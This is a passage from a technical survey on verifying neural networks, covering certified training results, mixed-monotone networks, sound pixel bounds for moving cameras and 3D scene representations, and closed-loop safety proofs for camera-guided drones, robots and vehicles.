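| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 25.92% / 17.87% | 34.24% / 20.79% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 28.85% / 20.46% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 37.56% / 26.09% | 39.80% / 30.45% |

Much of the apparent advantage of newer methods came from poor tuning of the older ones. For example, later researchers had dropped the gradual change in κ, which proved important for both IBP and CROWN-IBP. At a radius of 8/255, all four methods have results on the combined Pareto front and differ little, but at the smaller radii SABR and MTL-IBP are clearly ahead. SABR tends to give higher standard accuracy and MTL-IBP slightly higher certified accuracy.

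The tuned figures are somewhat too high. Kaulen and colleagues chose settings by their results on the test images, as is common, so that their figures would be comparable with earlier ones. When they chose settings on separate images for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, every method's front was worse. The certified accuracies are still correct for those test images, but they overstate how often the networks would be provably robust on new ones.

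### Mixed-monotone networks

A network can also have a design that makes its interval bounds easy to calculate. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, build a network as the difference of two subnetworks:

F(x) = P(x) − Q(x)

Both P and Q have only non-negative weights and activation functions that never fall, so neither output can fall when an input rises. For a box with lower limits l and upper limits u, the output therefore lies in

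[P(l) − Q(u), P(u) − Q(l)]

Running both subnetworks at these two opposite corners gives the bounds for any number of inputs. IBP gives the same interval on such a network because, when weights are non-negative, each layer's lower limits depend only on the previous layer's lower limits. In the researchers' tests, the two direct runs were 10 to 11 times faster than a standard IBP program.

The bounds can still be loose, and their width depends on how the network divides its function between P and Q. For example, the function 1 − |x − 1| has a true range of [0, 1] for x in [0, 2]. With P(x) = x and Q(x) = 2 max(x − 1, 0), the bounds are [−2, 2]. With P(x) = min(x, 1) and Q(x) = max(x − 1, 0), they are [−1, 1]. Fingerhut and colleagues add the width of the output interval to the training loss to steer the network towards divisions that give narrower bounds.

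No division gives a narrower interval than [−1, 1] here. The function first rises by 1, so P must rise by at least 1. The function then falls by 1, so Q must also rise by at least 1. The interval's width is the sum of these two rises, so it is at least 2. In general, the width is at least the largest total of the function's rises and falls along any path on which no input decreases.

This limit would matter for images. The edge detector ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both pixels in [0, 1], has range [0, 1], and IBP on the usual network computes this range exactly. But raising x₁ from 0 to 1 and then x₂ from 0 to 1 makes the output rise by 1 and then fall by 1, so a mixed-monotone network that computes the same function has an output interval at least twice as wide as that range. The design also rules out negative weights inside each subnetwork and cannot bound an existing network without retraining.

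Fingerhut and colleagues tested the design only on regression, where a network predicts numbers instead of classes. Their tasks were a pendulum, a system of water tanks and two mathematical functions, one with up to 100 inputs. Accuracy was close to that of unconstrained networks, differing by at most 0.011 in R², the share of variation that the predictions explain.

On the function with one input, the intervals of eight-layer networks were on average 5% wider than the range found by sampling. CROWN's intervals were 26% wider and α-CROWN's 0.2% wider. The two-corner calculation took 0.21 milliseconds, compared with 54 milliseconds for CROWN and 4.3 seconds for α-CROWN. The design did much worse with few layers. In another test, which used two-layer networks, its intervals were almost six times as wide as the sampled range, while zonotope bounds on the baseline were 8% wider than the sampled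 range.

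## How are pixel intervals computed when the camera moves?

Most of the boxes so far let every channel of an image vary by up to the same amount, ε. When a camera moves, the change differs from pixel to pixel, so a separate calculation is needed to find each pixel's limits.

### Why a fixed change and sampled views both fail

If a black object stands against a white background and the camera moves just far enough to shift the object by one pixel, some pixels along its outline change by 255 grey levels and the rest don't change. A uniform box, which lets every pixel change by up to ε grey levels, excludes the new picture at ε = 8. It needs ε = 255 to include the new picture, and then it contains every possible picture.

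In *Abstract Rendering*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) measured the pixel ranges in Habeeb and colleagues' interval images of a modelled street with trees. A pixel's range here is the distance between its darkest and brightest allowed colours, where black and white are 1.73 apart. When the camera could shift by 1 centimetre, the average range was 0.05 and the largest was 1.25.

Rendering many views from the region instead, and recording the lowest and highest value of each pixel, gives only an inner bound, because views between the samples may have pixel values outside it. This can happen with the renderer that Habeeb and colleagues use. Objects in their scenes consist of triangles. The renderer projects each triangle onto the image, moves each corner to the top-left corner of the pixel it falls in, and colours the pixels whose centres lie inside the resulting triangle.

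The drone camera has a focal length of 35 millimetres and an image 49 pixels wide, and one pixel covers about 146 millimetres at a distance of 10 metres. Suppose a vertical wire 1 millimetre thick hangs at that distance and the camera slides sideways by 146 millimetres. From almost every position, both edges of the wire fall in the same column of pixels, so the renderer moves them to the same line and the wire disappears. But for 1 millimetre of the slide, a pixel boundary lies between the two edges, and the wire fills a whole column. Fifty evenly spaced views are about 3 millimetres apart, so about two times in three, none of them shows the wire.

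### Regions from which the image stays the same

A region contains infinitely many camera positions, but there are only finitely many possible images, so many positions must share an image. In an earlier paper, *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Habeeb, Deka and colleagues consider a camera that always points in the same direction. They call a set of positions an invariant region if the camera captures the same image from all of them.

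For a triangle that is fully in view, the image depends only on which pixels its three corners fall in. Let s be the width that one pixel covers at a corner's distance from the camera. If the corner is at horizontal position x₀ and the camera at x, the corner falls in column

a = ⌊(x₀ − x)/s⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. It stays in that column as long as

x₀ − (a + 1)s < x ≤ x₀ − as

Rows work the same way. Each corner thus confines the camera to a rectangle, and the invariant region at a given distance is the overlap of the three rectangles. As the camera moves towards the triangle, s and the rectangles shrink, so the whole region looks like a pyramid with its top cut off.

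For example, a red triangle has corners at 23, 58 and 58 centimetres, at a distance where one pixel covers 10 centimetres, and the camera may be anywhere between −5 and 5 centimetres. The first corner moves from column 2 to column 1 when the camera passes 3 centimetres. The other two move from column 6 to column 5 when it passes −2 centimetres. If no corner changes rows, the camera's range splits into three invariant regions.

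| Camera position (cm) | Columns in the triangle's widest row |
|---|---|
| −5 to −2 | 2 to 5 |
| −2 to 3 | 2 to 4 |
| 3 to 5 | 1 to 4 |

To find all the invariant regions, the program uses a constraint solver to pick any position in the region of interest. It computes the invariant region around that position, excludes that region from the search, and repeats until no positions are left.

A similar idea existed for lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (2018) divides a robot's workspace into regions within which any given beam always hits the same obstacle edge. The measured distances still vary within such a region, whereas a camera image stays the same throughout an invariant region.

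Invariant regions for a whole scene are exact, but there are very many of them. Suppose a scene has 1,000 corners, and each crosses one column boundary and one row boundary as the camera moves through the region at a fixed distance. These crossings can cut the region into 1,001², or about a million, rectangles. The crossings of a single triangle's corners cut the region into at most 16 rectangles. A closed surface with 1,000 corners has about 2,000 triangles, so treating each triangle separately gives at most about 32,000 rectangles in total.

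### The interval-image algorithm

The 2024 algorithm therefore finds invariant regions for one triangle at a time and then combines the results. Combining them requires depths, because a nearer object hides whatever is behind it.

For each triangle and each of its invariant regions, the algorithm records a colour and an interval of depths for every pixel. Pixels inside the triangle's image get the triangle's colour. The formulas take this colour from the triangle's first corner, so they suit triangles of a single colour. Because depth varies as the camera moves within the region, the algorithm finds the smallest and largest depth of each corner, then interpolates between the corners to get the limits at each pixel's centre. Pixels outside the triangle's image get the background colour and an infinite depth. If part of the triangle is out of view, the algorithm cuts it off at the edge of the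 view and treats the cutting points as new corners.

Next, the algorithm merges the records for each triangle into intervals that run from the lowest to the highest value across the triangle's invariant regions. If the triangle covers a pixel from only some camera positions, its depth interval at that pixel extends to infinity.

Finally, the algorithm merges the triangles at each pixel. It finds the smallest upper depth limit among the triangles. At least one triangle is certain to be that close or closer, so any triangle whose lower depth limit is greater must be hidden. The algorithm drops the hidden triangles and takes the union of the remaining colour intervals.

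Habeeb and colleagues illustrate this with a 10 by 10 pixel image of a red triangle in front of a green one, against a white background.

| Pixel | Red triangle | Green triangle | Red, green and blue intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 3) | always red, depth [10, 10.5] | green or white, depth [20, ∞] | [255, 255], [0, 0], [0, 0] |
| (8, 3) | red or white, depth [10, ∞] | green or white, depth [20, ∞] | [0, 255], [0, 255], [0, 255] |

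At pixel (6, 3), the smallest upper depth limit is 10.5. The green triangle is at least 20 away, so the algorithm drops it and the pixel stays pure red. If the algorithm ignored depth, the union would also include green and white, and all three intervals would be [0, 255]. At pixel (8, 3), both upper limits are infinite because the camera may see past either triangle. The algorithm therefore keeps both, and the union spans the full range in every channel.

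### Why no view is left out

To prove the algorithm sound, take any camera position p in the region and any pixel. Suppose the camera sees triangle t from p in that pixel, at depth d.

The records for t include the invariant region that contains p, so the merged intervals for t include both the colour seen from p and the depth d. Interpolation gives each corner a non-negative weight, and the weights add up to 1 and stay fixed within an invariant region. If each corner's depth lies within its limits, the interpolated depth therefore lies within the interpolated limits.

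The last step is to show that the algorithm keeps t. It would drop t only if another triangle t′ had an upper depth limit below t's lower depth limit. From position p, t′ would then be closer than t, and the camera would see t′ instead. This contradicts the assumption, so t stays and its colours enter the union.

If the camera sees only background at the pixel, every triangle has infinite depth there from p. All the upper limits are then infinite, the algorithm drops nothing, and the union includes the background colour. ∎

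The intervals can be imprecise despite the proof. For example, a grey wall might consist of two triangles that meet along a diagonal. A pixel near the diagonal may show one triangle from some camera positions and the other from the rest, so the wall always covers it. But each triangle misses the pixel from some positions, so its depth interval reaches infinity. The algorithm does not detect that one of the triangles is always there, so it includes the white background and the colours of everything behind the wall in the pixel's interval. A smaller camera region narrows the band of pixels where this happens.

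Interval images are much faster to compute. In a scene of buildings with 5,187 edges, the 2023 method had found only 22 invariant regions after more than nine hours, while computing the interval image for the same region took three minutes.

### Pictures that no camera could take

Pixel (8, 3) can only be red, white or green, but its intervals allow all 256³ (about 16.8 million) colours, including blue and black, because they bound each channel separately. A better algorithm could not narrow the intervals, because each channel is 0 in at least one of these three colours and 255 in another.

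A box also doesn't record which pixel values can occur together. If the background is white in the three-region example, column 1 of the triangle's widest row is red only when the camera is beyond 3 centimetres, and column 5 is red only when the camera is at or below −2 centimetres. The two pixels are never both red, so they have three possible colour combinations. In the interval image, each pixel can independently take any of 65,536 colours, like the edge pixel described at the start, so the pair has about 4.3 billion combinations.

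One of these combinations shows a triangle five columns wide, though the triangle is at most four columns wide in any real view. If a network's output depends on the width of objects, this image may be a counterexample even though the network is correct on every real view.

Dividing the camera region removes such pictures. Column 1 is always white for positions from −5 to 0 centimetres, and column 5 is always white for positions from 0 to 5, so neither of the two smaller boxes contains the triangle that is too wide. Together, the boxes still cover every view.

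*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) represents the possible images with ImageStars instead of boxes. The pixels in an ImageStar share variables, which preserves the relationships between their values. The paper computes each pixel's interval by solving two linear programs, but the relationships are lost if the next calculation uses only these intervals instead of the ImageStar itself. The images come from a neural network that generates them from the system's state, so the intervals cover what that network can generate but may not cover what a real camera would record.

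### Rotated and shifted pictures

Rotating or shifting a flat picture, without any 3D scene, also affects different pixels differently. In a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit, a 10-degree rotation moves the corner pixels by 3.3 pixels and the four central ones by about 0.12.

Singh and colleagues handle rotation by running the rotation program on intervals. To find the brightness of a pixel in the rotated picture, the program rotates the pixel's position back by the angle θ. It then averages the original pixels around that point, giving a pixel at distance r the weight max(0, 1 − r) and dividing by the total weight. If θ is given as an interval, then its sine and cosine, the position in the original picture, and the weights are each computed as intervals too.

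Plain interval arithmetic treats the weights as independent and gives loose results, so Singh and colleagues improve the last step in two ways. They go through the possible neighbouring pixels case by case. They also intersect the interval from interval arithmetic with the range between the smallest and largest terms, since an average must lie in that range. The original picture may itself be an interval image, so the method can cover small brightness changes followed by a rotation.

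The intervals still become too loose over a wide range of angles, so Singh and colleagues again split the range, this time into n parts, and analyse the network separately for each. They divide each part into m smaller ones, compute pixel intervals for these, and take the tightest box around the results. With n = 10 and m = 20, a range of 20 degrees takes 200 runs of the rotation program, each covering a tenth of a degree, but only ten runs of the network analysis, which takes more computation. This method gave the first robustness proofs for rotations that average neighbouring pixels.

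Boxes lose more precision than necessary here, because a single number, the angle, determines every pixel. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader et al., 2019) uses this fact in a system called DeepG, which bounds each pixel from below and above by linear functions of the angle or shift. DeepG first fits the two functions to sampled values, then calculates how far the true pixel value could cross them between samples and moves them outwards by that amount. The choice of samples therefore affects how tight the bounds are, but not their soundness.

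Linear bounds preserve relations between pixels that intervals lose. For example, suppose a line one pixel wide, with brightness 100 on a black background, shifts right by t pixels, where t is between 0 and 1. Averaging gives the pixel it leaves a brightness of 100(1 − t) and the pixel it enters a brightness of 100t, so their sum is always 100. With intervals, each pixel has the range [0, 100] and the sum has the range [0, 200]. The intervals also allow an image with no line and another with a line twice as wide. Linear bounds keep t in both expressions, so it cancels when they are added and the sum is exactly 100.

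### Movements of a hundredth of a millimetre

In the MetaRoom benchmark, a network must identify which of 20 kinds of object is in view as a camera moves in an indoor scene. The camera either shifts along one axis or turns about another, by amounts such as 0.00001 metres or 0.00025 degrees. According to Ladner and colleagues, the benchmark's designers compute the pixel intervals by projecting a very dense cloud of coloured 3D points onto images of 32 by 56 pixels and recording each pixel's lower and upper limits over the movement.

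These movements are tiny. If the 56 columns span 60 degrees, a turn of 0.00025 degrees shifts the picture by about 1/4,000 of a pixel. One likely reason they are so small is that each pixel takes the colour of the nearest point that projects into it, so the colour changes abruptly when a point crosses a pixel boundary. In a very dense cloud some points are always close to a boundary, so even a small movement can give many pixels wide intervals.

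Verifiers receive only the computed pixel intervals. The 93 proofs by alpha-beta-CROWN in the 2026 competition therefore cover the moving camera only if the intervals from the projection step include every view from the camera's possible positions. The six known counterexamples may be images that no single camera position produces.

### Making the camera part of the network

If the camera is written as a network, no box of images is needed. Cruz and Shoukry (2022) do this in *NNLander-VeriF* for an aircraft that uses a camera to land. They express the geometry of a pinhole camera as layers with hand-set weights and place these in front of the controller's network. The combined network takes the aircraft's position and angles as inputs instead of thousands of pixels.

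Two ReLUs are enough for a simple pixel. Suppose the edge of a white runway lies e pixel widths to the right of a pixel's left border. The runway then fills this share of the pixel:

ReLU(e) − ReLU(e − 1)

The share is 0 when e is negative, e when e is between 0 and 1, and 1 when e is above 1. Because every pixel depends on the same few inputs, linear bounds can preserve the dependencies between pixels, and splitting the inputs is practical.

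NNLander-VeriF relies on a very simple scene. Habeeb and colleagues point out that it has only black and white pixels and a runway with a simple geometric shape, and that the system may still be safe when NNLander-VeriF fails to prove it. A street with thousands of triangles would need a far larger camera network, because the network would have to compute which triangle is nearest at each pixel.

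*Perception with Guarantees* (2026) also uses a pinhole camera and black-and-white pixels, but it works in the opposite direction, from one image of a known target to a guaranteed estimate of the camera's position and orientation. The images come from an event-based camera, which detects edges reliably, and the guarantee assumes that noise never switches off a pixel along the target's edges.

### Scenes learned from photographs

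Triangle models of real places take a lot of work to build. A newer method represents a scene by Gaussian splats, fuzzy coloured blobs that software fits to ordinary photographs. To colour a pixel, the renderer projects every blob onto the image, calculates its opacity at that pixel, and blends the colours from front to back. If blob i has colour cᵢ and opacity aᵢ, it contributes cᵢaᵢ times the product of 1 − aⱼ over all blobs j in front of it.

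Li and colleagues compute sound pixel intervals for such scenes with the program AbstractSplat. It carries linear bounds from the camera's position and orientation through each rendering step, as CROWN does through the layers of a network. Two steps needed new rules, including the inversion of a matrix that describes each blob's shape. For the inversion, they use a series of additions and multiplications plus a bound on the remainder. In their example, this reduces the width of the bounds from 1.22 to 0.70, while sampling gives a width of 0.66.

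The other is sorting the blobs by depth. Take two white blobs with opacities 0.8 and 0.5 at depths x and x + 1, where x may be anything from −1 to 1. The first blob is always in front, so the pixel's brightness is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. But the depth intervals, [−1, 1] and [0, 2], overlap. A calculation that sorts on intervals has to allow either blob in either place, so both places get the opacity interval [0.5, 0.8]. The brightness is then

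[0.5, 0.8] + [0.2, 0.5] × [0.5, 0.8] = [0.6, 1.2]

and the upper limit is brighter than white. AbstractSplat doesn't sort. For each pair of blobs, it checks the sign of the difference in depth. Here the difference is (x + 1) − x, which linear bounds reduce to exactly 1, and the result is exactly 0.9.

Li and colleagues compared AbstractSplat with the triangle method on two scenes, a city model and a street with trees, using 49-by-49-pixel images. They trained the splats on pictures of the triangle models. The table gives the time to compute one interval image and the average and largest pixel range, on the scale where black and white are 1.73 apart.

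| Scene and shift | Splats: time | Average | Largest | Triangles: time | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street, 0.01 | 125 s | 0.07 | 0.74 | 222 s | 0.05 | 1.25 |
| Street, 0.02 | 124 s | 0.24 | 1.54 | 251 s | 0.05 | 1.25 |
| City, 0.01 | 105 s | 0.11 | 0.66 | 26 min | 0.11 | 1.59 |
| City, 0.03 | 111 s | 0.32 | 1.54 | 29 min | 0.14 | 1.65 |

The splat method is faster, especially in the city, and its widest interval is narrower at the smallest shift. But its average range more than triples when the street camera may shift twice as far, while the triangle method's average stays at 0.05. Unlike the triangle method, AbstractSplat can also handle a turning camera, but its bounds are loose. In the city, a turn of up to 0.001 radians, or 0.06 degrees, gives an average range of 0.51.

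Splitting the camera movement into more parts gives narrower ranges but takes longer. For a movement of 10 metres in the street scene, 100 parts gave an average range of 0.47 in 48 minutes, and 200 parts gave 0.41 in 82 minutes. Randomly sampled views had an average range of 0.18, so the true average range lies between 0.18 and 0.41.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Rendering*, a later paper with the same main title, extend the method to neural radiance fields. These are networks that give the colour and density at any point in a scene. The renderer samples points along the line of sight and blends them. In the usual formula, the opacity of a point near the camera appears again in the term for every point behind it, which causes the dependency problem. Ji and colleagues work from the back to the front instead:

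new colour = aᵢcᵢ + (1 − aᵢ) × colour so far

Each opacity now enters the computation at only one step. In an example with five points whose opacities may each vary by 0.1, the brightness interval shrinks from [0.780, 1.029] to [0.826, 0.926]. Across ten thousand random samples, the brightness ranged from 0.831 to 0.922.

They then passed the interval images to a CIFAR-10 classifier while a modelled camera circled an object. For an aeroplane seen from 40 metres, they divided the circle into 62,832 arcs, each about 4 millimetres long. In 19 hours, they proved that the classifier answers "aeroplane" everywhere on 74.5% of the arcs. Sampling found errors on 4.0%, and the remaining 21.5% are undecided. For a truck, they proved the answer correct on 31.9% of the arcs and sampling found errors on 28.2%, which leaves 39.9% undecided. Some arcs may be undecided because the method bounds each pixel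 separately and ignores the links between neighbours, so the interval images include pictures that the camera could never produce.

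## How do output bounds show that a camera-guided vehicle is safe?

An interval image covers every picture a camera could take from one region, but a moving vehicle steers based on each picture, and its new position determines the next one. A safety proof therefore has to bound the whole loop, from position to picture to steering and back to position. Habeeb and colleagues do this with a program called CamVerif, which uses the interval images described in the previous section.

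### One control cycle with sets

After each picture, a controller turns the network's output ("left", "straight" or "right") into a velocity, which the vehicle keeps until the next picture. In the drone model, "straight" moves the vehicle one step length forward. "Left" and "right" move it 30 degrees to that side, so it travels half a step length sideways and 0.87 step lengths forward. A trajectory is safe if it reaches a target region without hitting any triangle in the scene.

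CamVerif runs the same cycle on a region of positions, usually a cube 1 centimetre wide:

1. It computes an interval image that covers every view from the region.
2. It finds the directions the network might choose for images in that box.
3. It shifts the region by the movement that belongs to each of these directions, which gives one new region per direction.

All positions in a region move by the same amount, so the region keeps its size. Uncertainty about the network's output adds regions instead of enlarging them.

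In the second step, CamVerif queries the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN once for each direction, such as "left", to check whether any image in the box gives that direction the highest logit. If none does, CamVerif drops that direction.

This can rule out more classes than comparing them in pairs. Suppose the logits depend on a single pixel t between 0 and 1, with 0 for "left", 2 − 3t for "straight" and 3t − 1 for "right". "Left" beats "straight" when t is 1 and beats "right" when t is 0, so neither class beats "left" for every t, and comparing pairs cannot exclude "left". But for every t, at least one of the other two logits is 0.5 or more, so "left" never wins and the query excludes it.

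### A tree of regions

The regions form a tree. Its root is the starting region, and each branch is a direction that the queries did not exclude. For every branch, CamVerif checks whether any triangle in the scene intersects the volume that the region sweeps through on its way to the next one. It stops extending a branch once the branch's region lies entirely inside the target. Every step moves the vehicle forward by at least a minimum distance, so the tree is finite.

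Every real trajectory follows some path through this tree, because the interval images include every view and the queries never exclude a direction that the network selects. If no swept volume touches a triangle, the vehicle is safe wherever in the root it starts.

When a volume touches a triangle, it may be a false alarm. The network might output "left" only for a picture that no camera could take, or only from positions where the vehicle would miss the obstacle. CamVerif therefore traces the colliding part of the region back to the most recent point where the tree branched. It computes a new interval image for this smaller part and repeats the queries.

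Suppose a region is 10 millimetres wide and a tree stands to the left. The network outputs "left" at positions below 4 millimetres and "straight" at the rest.

- If only positions between 6 and 8 millimetres would hit the tree by going left, the smaller interval image may be precise enough to exclude "left". The collision is then false.
- If positions between 3 and 5 millimetres would hit it, both directions remain possible. CamVerif cuts the part into smaller pieces, and a piece below 4 millimetres for which "left" is the only answer confirms that this turn can happen.

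In a longer tree, the program then repeats the check at the previous branching point. When no earlier branching remains, every starting position leads to this path, so the collision is real. If a piece is still undecided after a set number of rounds of cutting, CamVerif switches to invariant regions. The camera captures the same image from every position in such a region. Habeeb and colleagues prove that with this fallback the procedure always ends, and that it returns "safe" exactly when every trajectory is safe.

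### Results for a drone and a warehouse robot

The first test vehicle was a model of a quadcopter that follows roads. Its camera takes 49-by-49-pixel pictures, and its network has three convolutional and two fully connected layers. The second was a warehouse robot that follows a yellow line on the floor, and its network was trained on pictures of a modelled warehouse. The scenes ranged from a few trees beside a road to two parts of London taken from OpenStreetMap.

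Habeeb and colleagues compared CamVerif with AirVerif, their 2023 program. AirVerif divides each region into invariant regions, groups those for which the network gives the same direction, and moves each group as a whole. It runs the network on one ordinary image per invariant region, so it needs no bounds on the network's outputs.

The table shows some of the runs that ended in a proof of safety. The last column gives how many directions the queries excluded, out of three per region.

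| Scene | Edges | Distance | AirVerif | CamVerif | Regions | Directions excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| env1 | 36 | 10.5 m | 178 s | 204 s | 12 | 24 of 36 |
| env2 | 39 | 10.5 m | 126 s | 11,340 s | 84 | 124 of 252 |
| env6 | 336 | 10.5 m | 1,038 s | 721 s | 12 | 24 of 36 |
| Buildings | 5,187 | 6.5 m | did not finish | 2,902 s | 12 | 23 of 36 |
| Warehouse 5 | 50,376 | 10.5 m | did not finish | 128,220 s | 218 | 81 of 654 |
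| London 1 | 68,400 | 10.5 m | did not finish | 296,700 s | 403 | 0 of 1,209 |
| London 2 | 95,850 | 10.5 m | did not finish | 275,100 s | 397 | 5 of 1,191 |

CamVerif settled 28 cases, proving 21 safe and finding real collisions in 7. AirVerif finished only 15 of them, and none of the 12 with more than 700 edges. AirVerif was faster in 12 of those 15. The largest ratio of running times was in env2, where CamVerif took 90 times as long. CamVerif found three false collisions there and had to split the region into 240 pieces to rule them out.

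The result can depend on the size of the starting region. In env2, the vehicle is safe from every position in a 1-centimetre cube, but CamVerif found a collision when the cube was 3 centimetres wide. Covering a starting area of one square metre with 1-centimetre cubes would take 10,000 runs. If each run took 204 seconds, as in env1, they would take almost 24 days in total.

### What the excluded directions show

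In env1, the queries excluded 24 of 36 directions, leaving 12 for 12 regions. The network always outputs a direction, so each region must keep at least one, and therefore exactly one. The bounds were precise enough to determine every turn, and the proof depends on the network's behaviour.

In London 1, by contrast, the queries excluded no directions, and no swept volume touched a building. The vehicle would therefore be safe with any network that chooses among the same three directions, even one that chooses at random. A program could have proved this by checking the geometry alone, without rendering an image, whereas CamVerif took more than 82 hours. In London 2, the bounds excluded 5 of 1,191 directions, so safety hardly depended on the network either.

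Habeeb and colleagues report that interval images excluded 35.63% of directions on average across their scenes. This average weights a scene with 3 regions the same as one with 403. Across the 28 settled cases combined, interval images excluded 1,421 of 9,573 directions, or about 15%.

The London trees are also surprisingly small. If every region had three children of its own, 11 steps would produce more than 88,000 regions. The trees are probably smaller because going left and then straight leads to the same place as going straight and then left, so the program can reuse the region.

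Longer runs are harder to verify. In five further cases, all with the target 25.5 metres away, CamVerif had no answer after 20 hours. Three were outdoor scenes that it had already proved safe over 6.5 metres. The other two were warehouses that it had proved safe over 10.5 metres from a different starting region. Habeeb and colleagues expect that CamVerif would prove all five safe given enough time, but their theorem guarantees only that it will eventually give an answer, which may not be "safe".

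The steps in these tests are also long. Covering 10.5 metres in Env1 took only 12 steps of almost 0.9 metres each. The real drone takes a picture about every 33 milliseconds, so it would have to fly at about 95 kilometres an hour to move that far between pictures. At walking pace it would take more than 200 pictures over the 10.5 metres, and the tree would have far more levels.

### Searching for collisions with regions

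Regions can also help find failures. Habeeb and colleagues gave AirVerif a search mode that first explores the regions from which the network seems to steer towards an obstacle. They compared it with simulations from random starting points, ordered by the same rule, for 30 minutes per scene.

In seven scenes with few collisions, the simulations found none, while the region search found between 1 and 12, because moving a whole region forward detects a collision even if only a small part of the region leads to it. In two scenes with many collisions, the simulations found more than the region search (23 and 15, compared with 8 and 3) because each simulated run takes much less time.

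### Replacing the camera with a generative network

CamVerif needs a triangle model of the scene, which cannot describe some things that change a real image, such as weather. Other researchers instead train a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN) to produce the images. Its inputs are the vehicle's state, such as its distance from an obstacle, and a few random numbers called latent variables, which represent everything else that can vary.

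Joining the cGAN to the steering network gives one larger network with only a few inputs, so a verifier can split the ranges of those inputs instead of the ranges of thousands of pixels. A proof then covers every image the cGAN can produce for latent variables within chosen limits, but not real camera images that the cGAN cannot produce.

These vehicles steer or brake by a continuous amount, so their regions can grow, and errors build up over time. Cai, Fan and Bak, in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems*, identify two causes. One is the dependency problem. The controller's action depends on the vehicle's position, but an earlier method combined their intervals as if the two were independent. Treating the vehicle's motion as another layer of the network preserves this dependence.

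The other cause is rounding. The method divides the possible states into a grid of cells, and if a region touches any part of a cell, the whole cell counts as reachable. In the emergency-braking test, a car approaches a stationary vehicle, the cells are 0.6 metres long, and the controller acts every 0.05 seconds. A car travelling at up to 0.3 metres per second moves at most 1.5 centimetres per step, but that is enough to touch the next cell, and on the following step the one after it. In the analysis, the car can therefore advance 0.6 metres per step, or 12 metres per second, until it hits the obstacle.

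Cai and colleagues reduce this error by joining several copies of the loop into one network and rounding only at the end. They divided the braking car's state space into 10,000 cells and found collisions in simulations starting from 3,463 of them.

| Steps analysed together | Cells proved safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6,537 |
| 2 | 384 | 6,153 |
| 3 | 2,669 | 3,868 |

With more than three steps, the network was too large to analyse in a practical time. Running the controller 10 times a second instead of 20 left only 7.4% of cells undecided, but the car braked slightly worse and the number of unsafe cells rose by 1.7%.

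Another test used an aircraft that steers along a taxiway. All the methods proved that the aircraft settles near the centre line, but with different precision. The earlier method ended with 661 reachable cells. Keeping the dependencies within each step reduced this to 383, and analysing two steps together reduced it to 240, so the earlier method's final region was 175% larger than the smallest.

### What the random inputs should mean

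Latent variables in a cGAN have no definite physical meaning, so nobody can say which weather or lighting a proof covers. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* removes them, so that each state produces exactly one image. Training gives more weight to pixels that change the controller's action when covered. The bounds on how far each trajectory is from breaking its safety property were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a cGAN.

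Part of that gain comes from proving less, since a model with one image per state leaves out changes in lighting. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) keep a few latent variables but tie each to a physical quantity, such as lighting, with a known range, so a proof covers a stated set of conditions. Their verifier allows these conditions to change at every step, although they stayed fixed within each training run. This adds unlikely sequences, such as flickering light, which makes safety harder to prove but doesn't make the proof unsound.

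Akinwande and colleagues also combined several kinds of analysis on the braking test. They first simulated many trajectories to find unsafe cells. For the remaining cells, they bounded the motion forwards, split cells where the bounds were too loose, and analysed several steps together. They then worked backwards from the collision to find which states could lead to it, and checked that the car could not reach any of them. This settled every cell for the cGAN from the earlier test, including the 38% that had remained undecided. With their own camera model, it settled over 80% of cells on a colour version of the test that no one had verified before.

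### Replacing the camera with probabilities

A statistical model of a network's errors leaves out the images. In *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) studied TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway. They sorted headings into three classes and counted the network's mistakes on 11,108 pictures. For example, when the aircraft pointed to the right, the network misclassified it as pointing straight ahead in 744 of 1,972 pictures (37.7%).

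These frequencies replace the camera and the network. A program called PRISM then calculates the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far within a given number of steps. The calculation takes less than 0.1 seconds for 30 steps, because its size depends on the number of classes, not the size of the network.

The result describes average behaviour and assumes that the test pictures are independent samples from the conditions the aircraft will meet. The model also draws the error at each step independently. If the aircraft keeps pointing right, the model's probability of four wrong "straight ahead" readings in a row is 0.377⁴, or 2%. But if low sun causes the error, the sun will still be low in the next picture, and four errors in a row could be almost as common as one.

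Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals to account for the limited number of pictures, but could compute them for only four steps within a two-hour limit. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) builds the uncertainty into the model by giving each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single value, which makes the model more likely to include the true system.

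### Fixed views and still scenes

CamVerif and AirVerif assume that the camera always points in the same direction. When the modelled drone goes left, it slides diagonally with its camera still facing forward, whereas a real drone may turn, which would change the image. Habeeb and colleagues suggest adding three angles to the vehicle's state, which would make the regions six-dimensional. They also treat the vehicle as a point, so a trajectory that passes a millimetre from a wall counts as safe. Giving the vehicle a volume would be easier than adding the angles.

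Only the vehicle moves in these scenes. The learned cameras can include a change in its heading, as in the taxiway tests, but the car ahead in the braking test stands still, and no pedestrian steps into the road. A moving object would add its position and speed to the state, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

The scenes are also synthetic. Habeeb and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Fremont and colleagues as evidence that such results carry over to real vehicles. Fremont and colleagues repeated simulated driving scenarios on a real test track. Of the runs that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and of the runs that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track. A proof about the simulated scene would not have revealed that the remaining 6.7% were unsafe in reality.

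## When can a computed bound be wrong?

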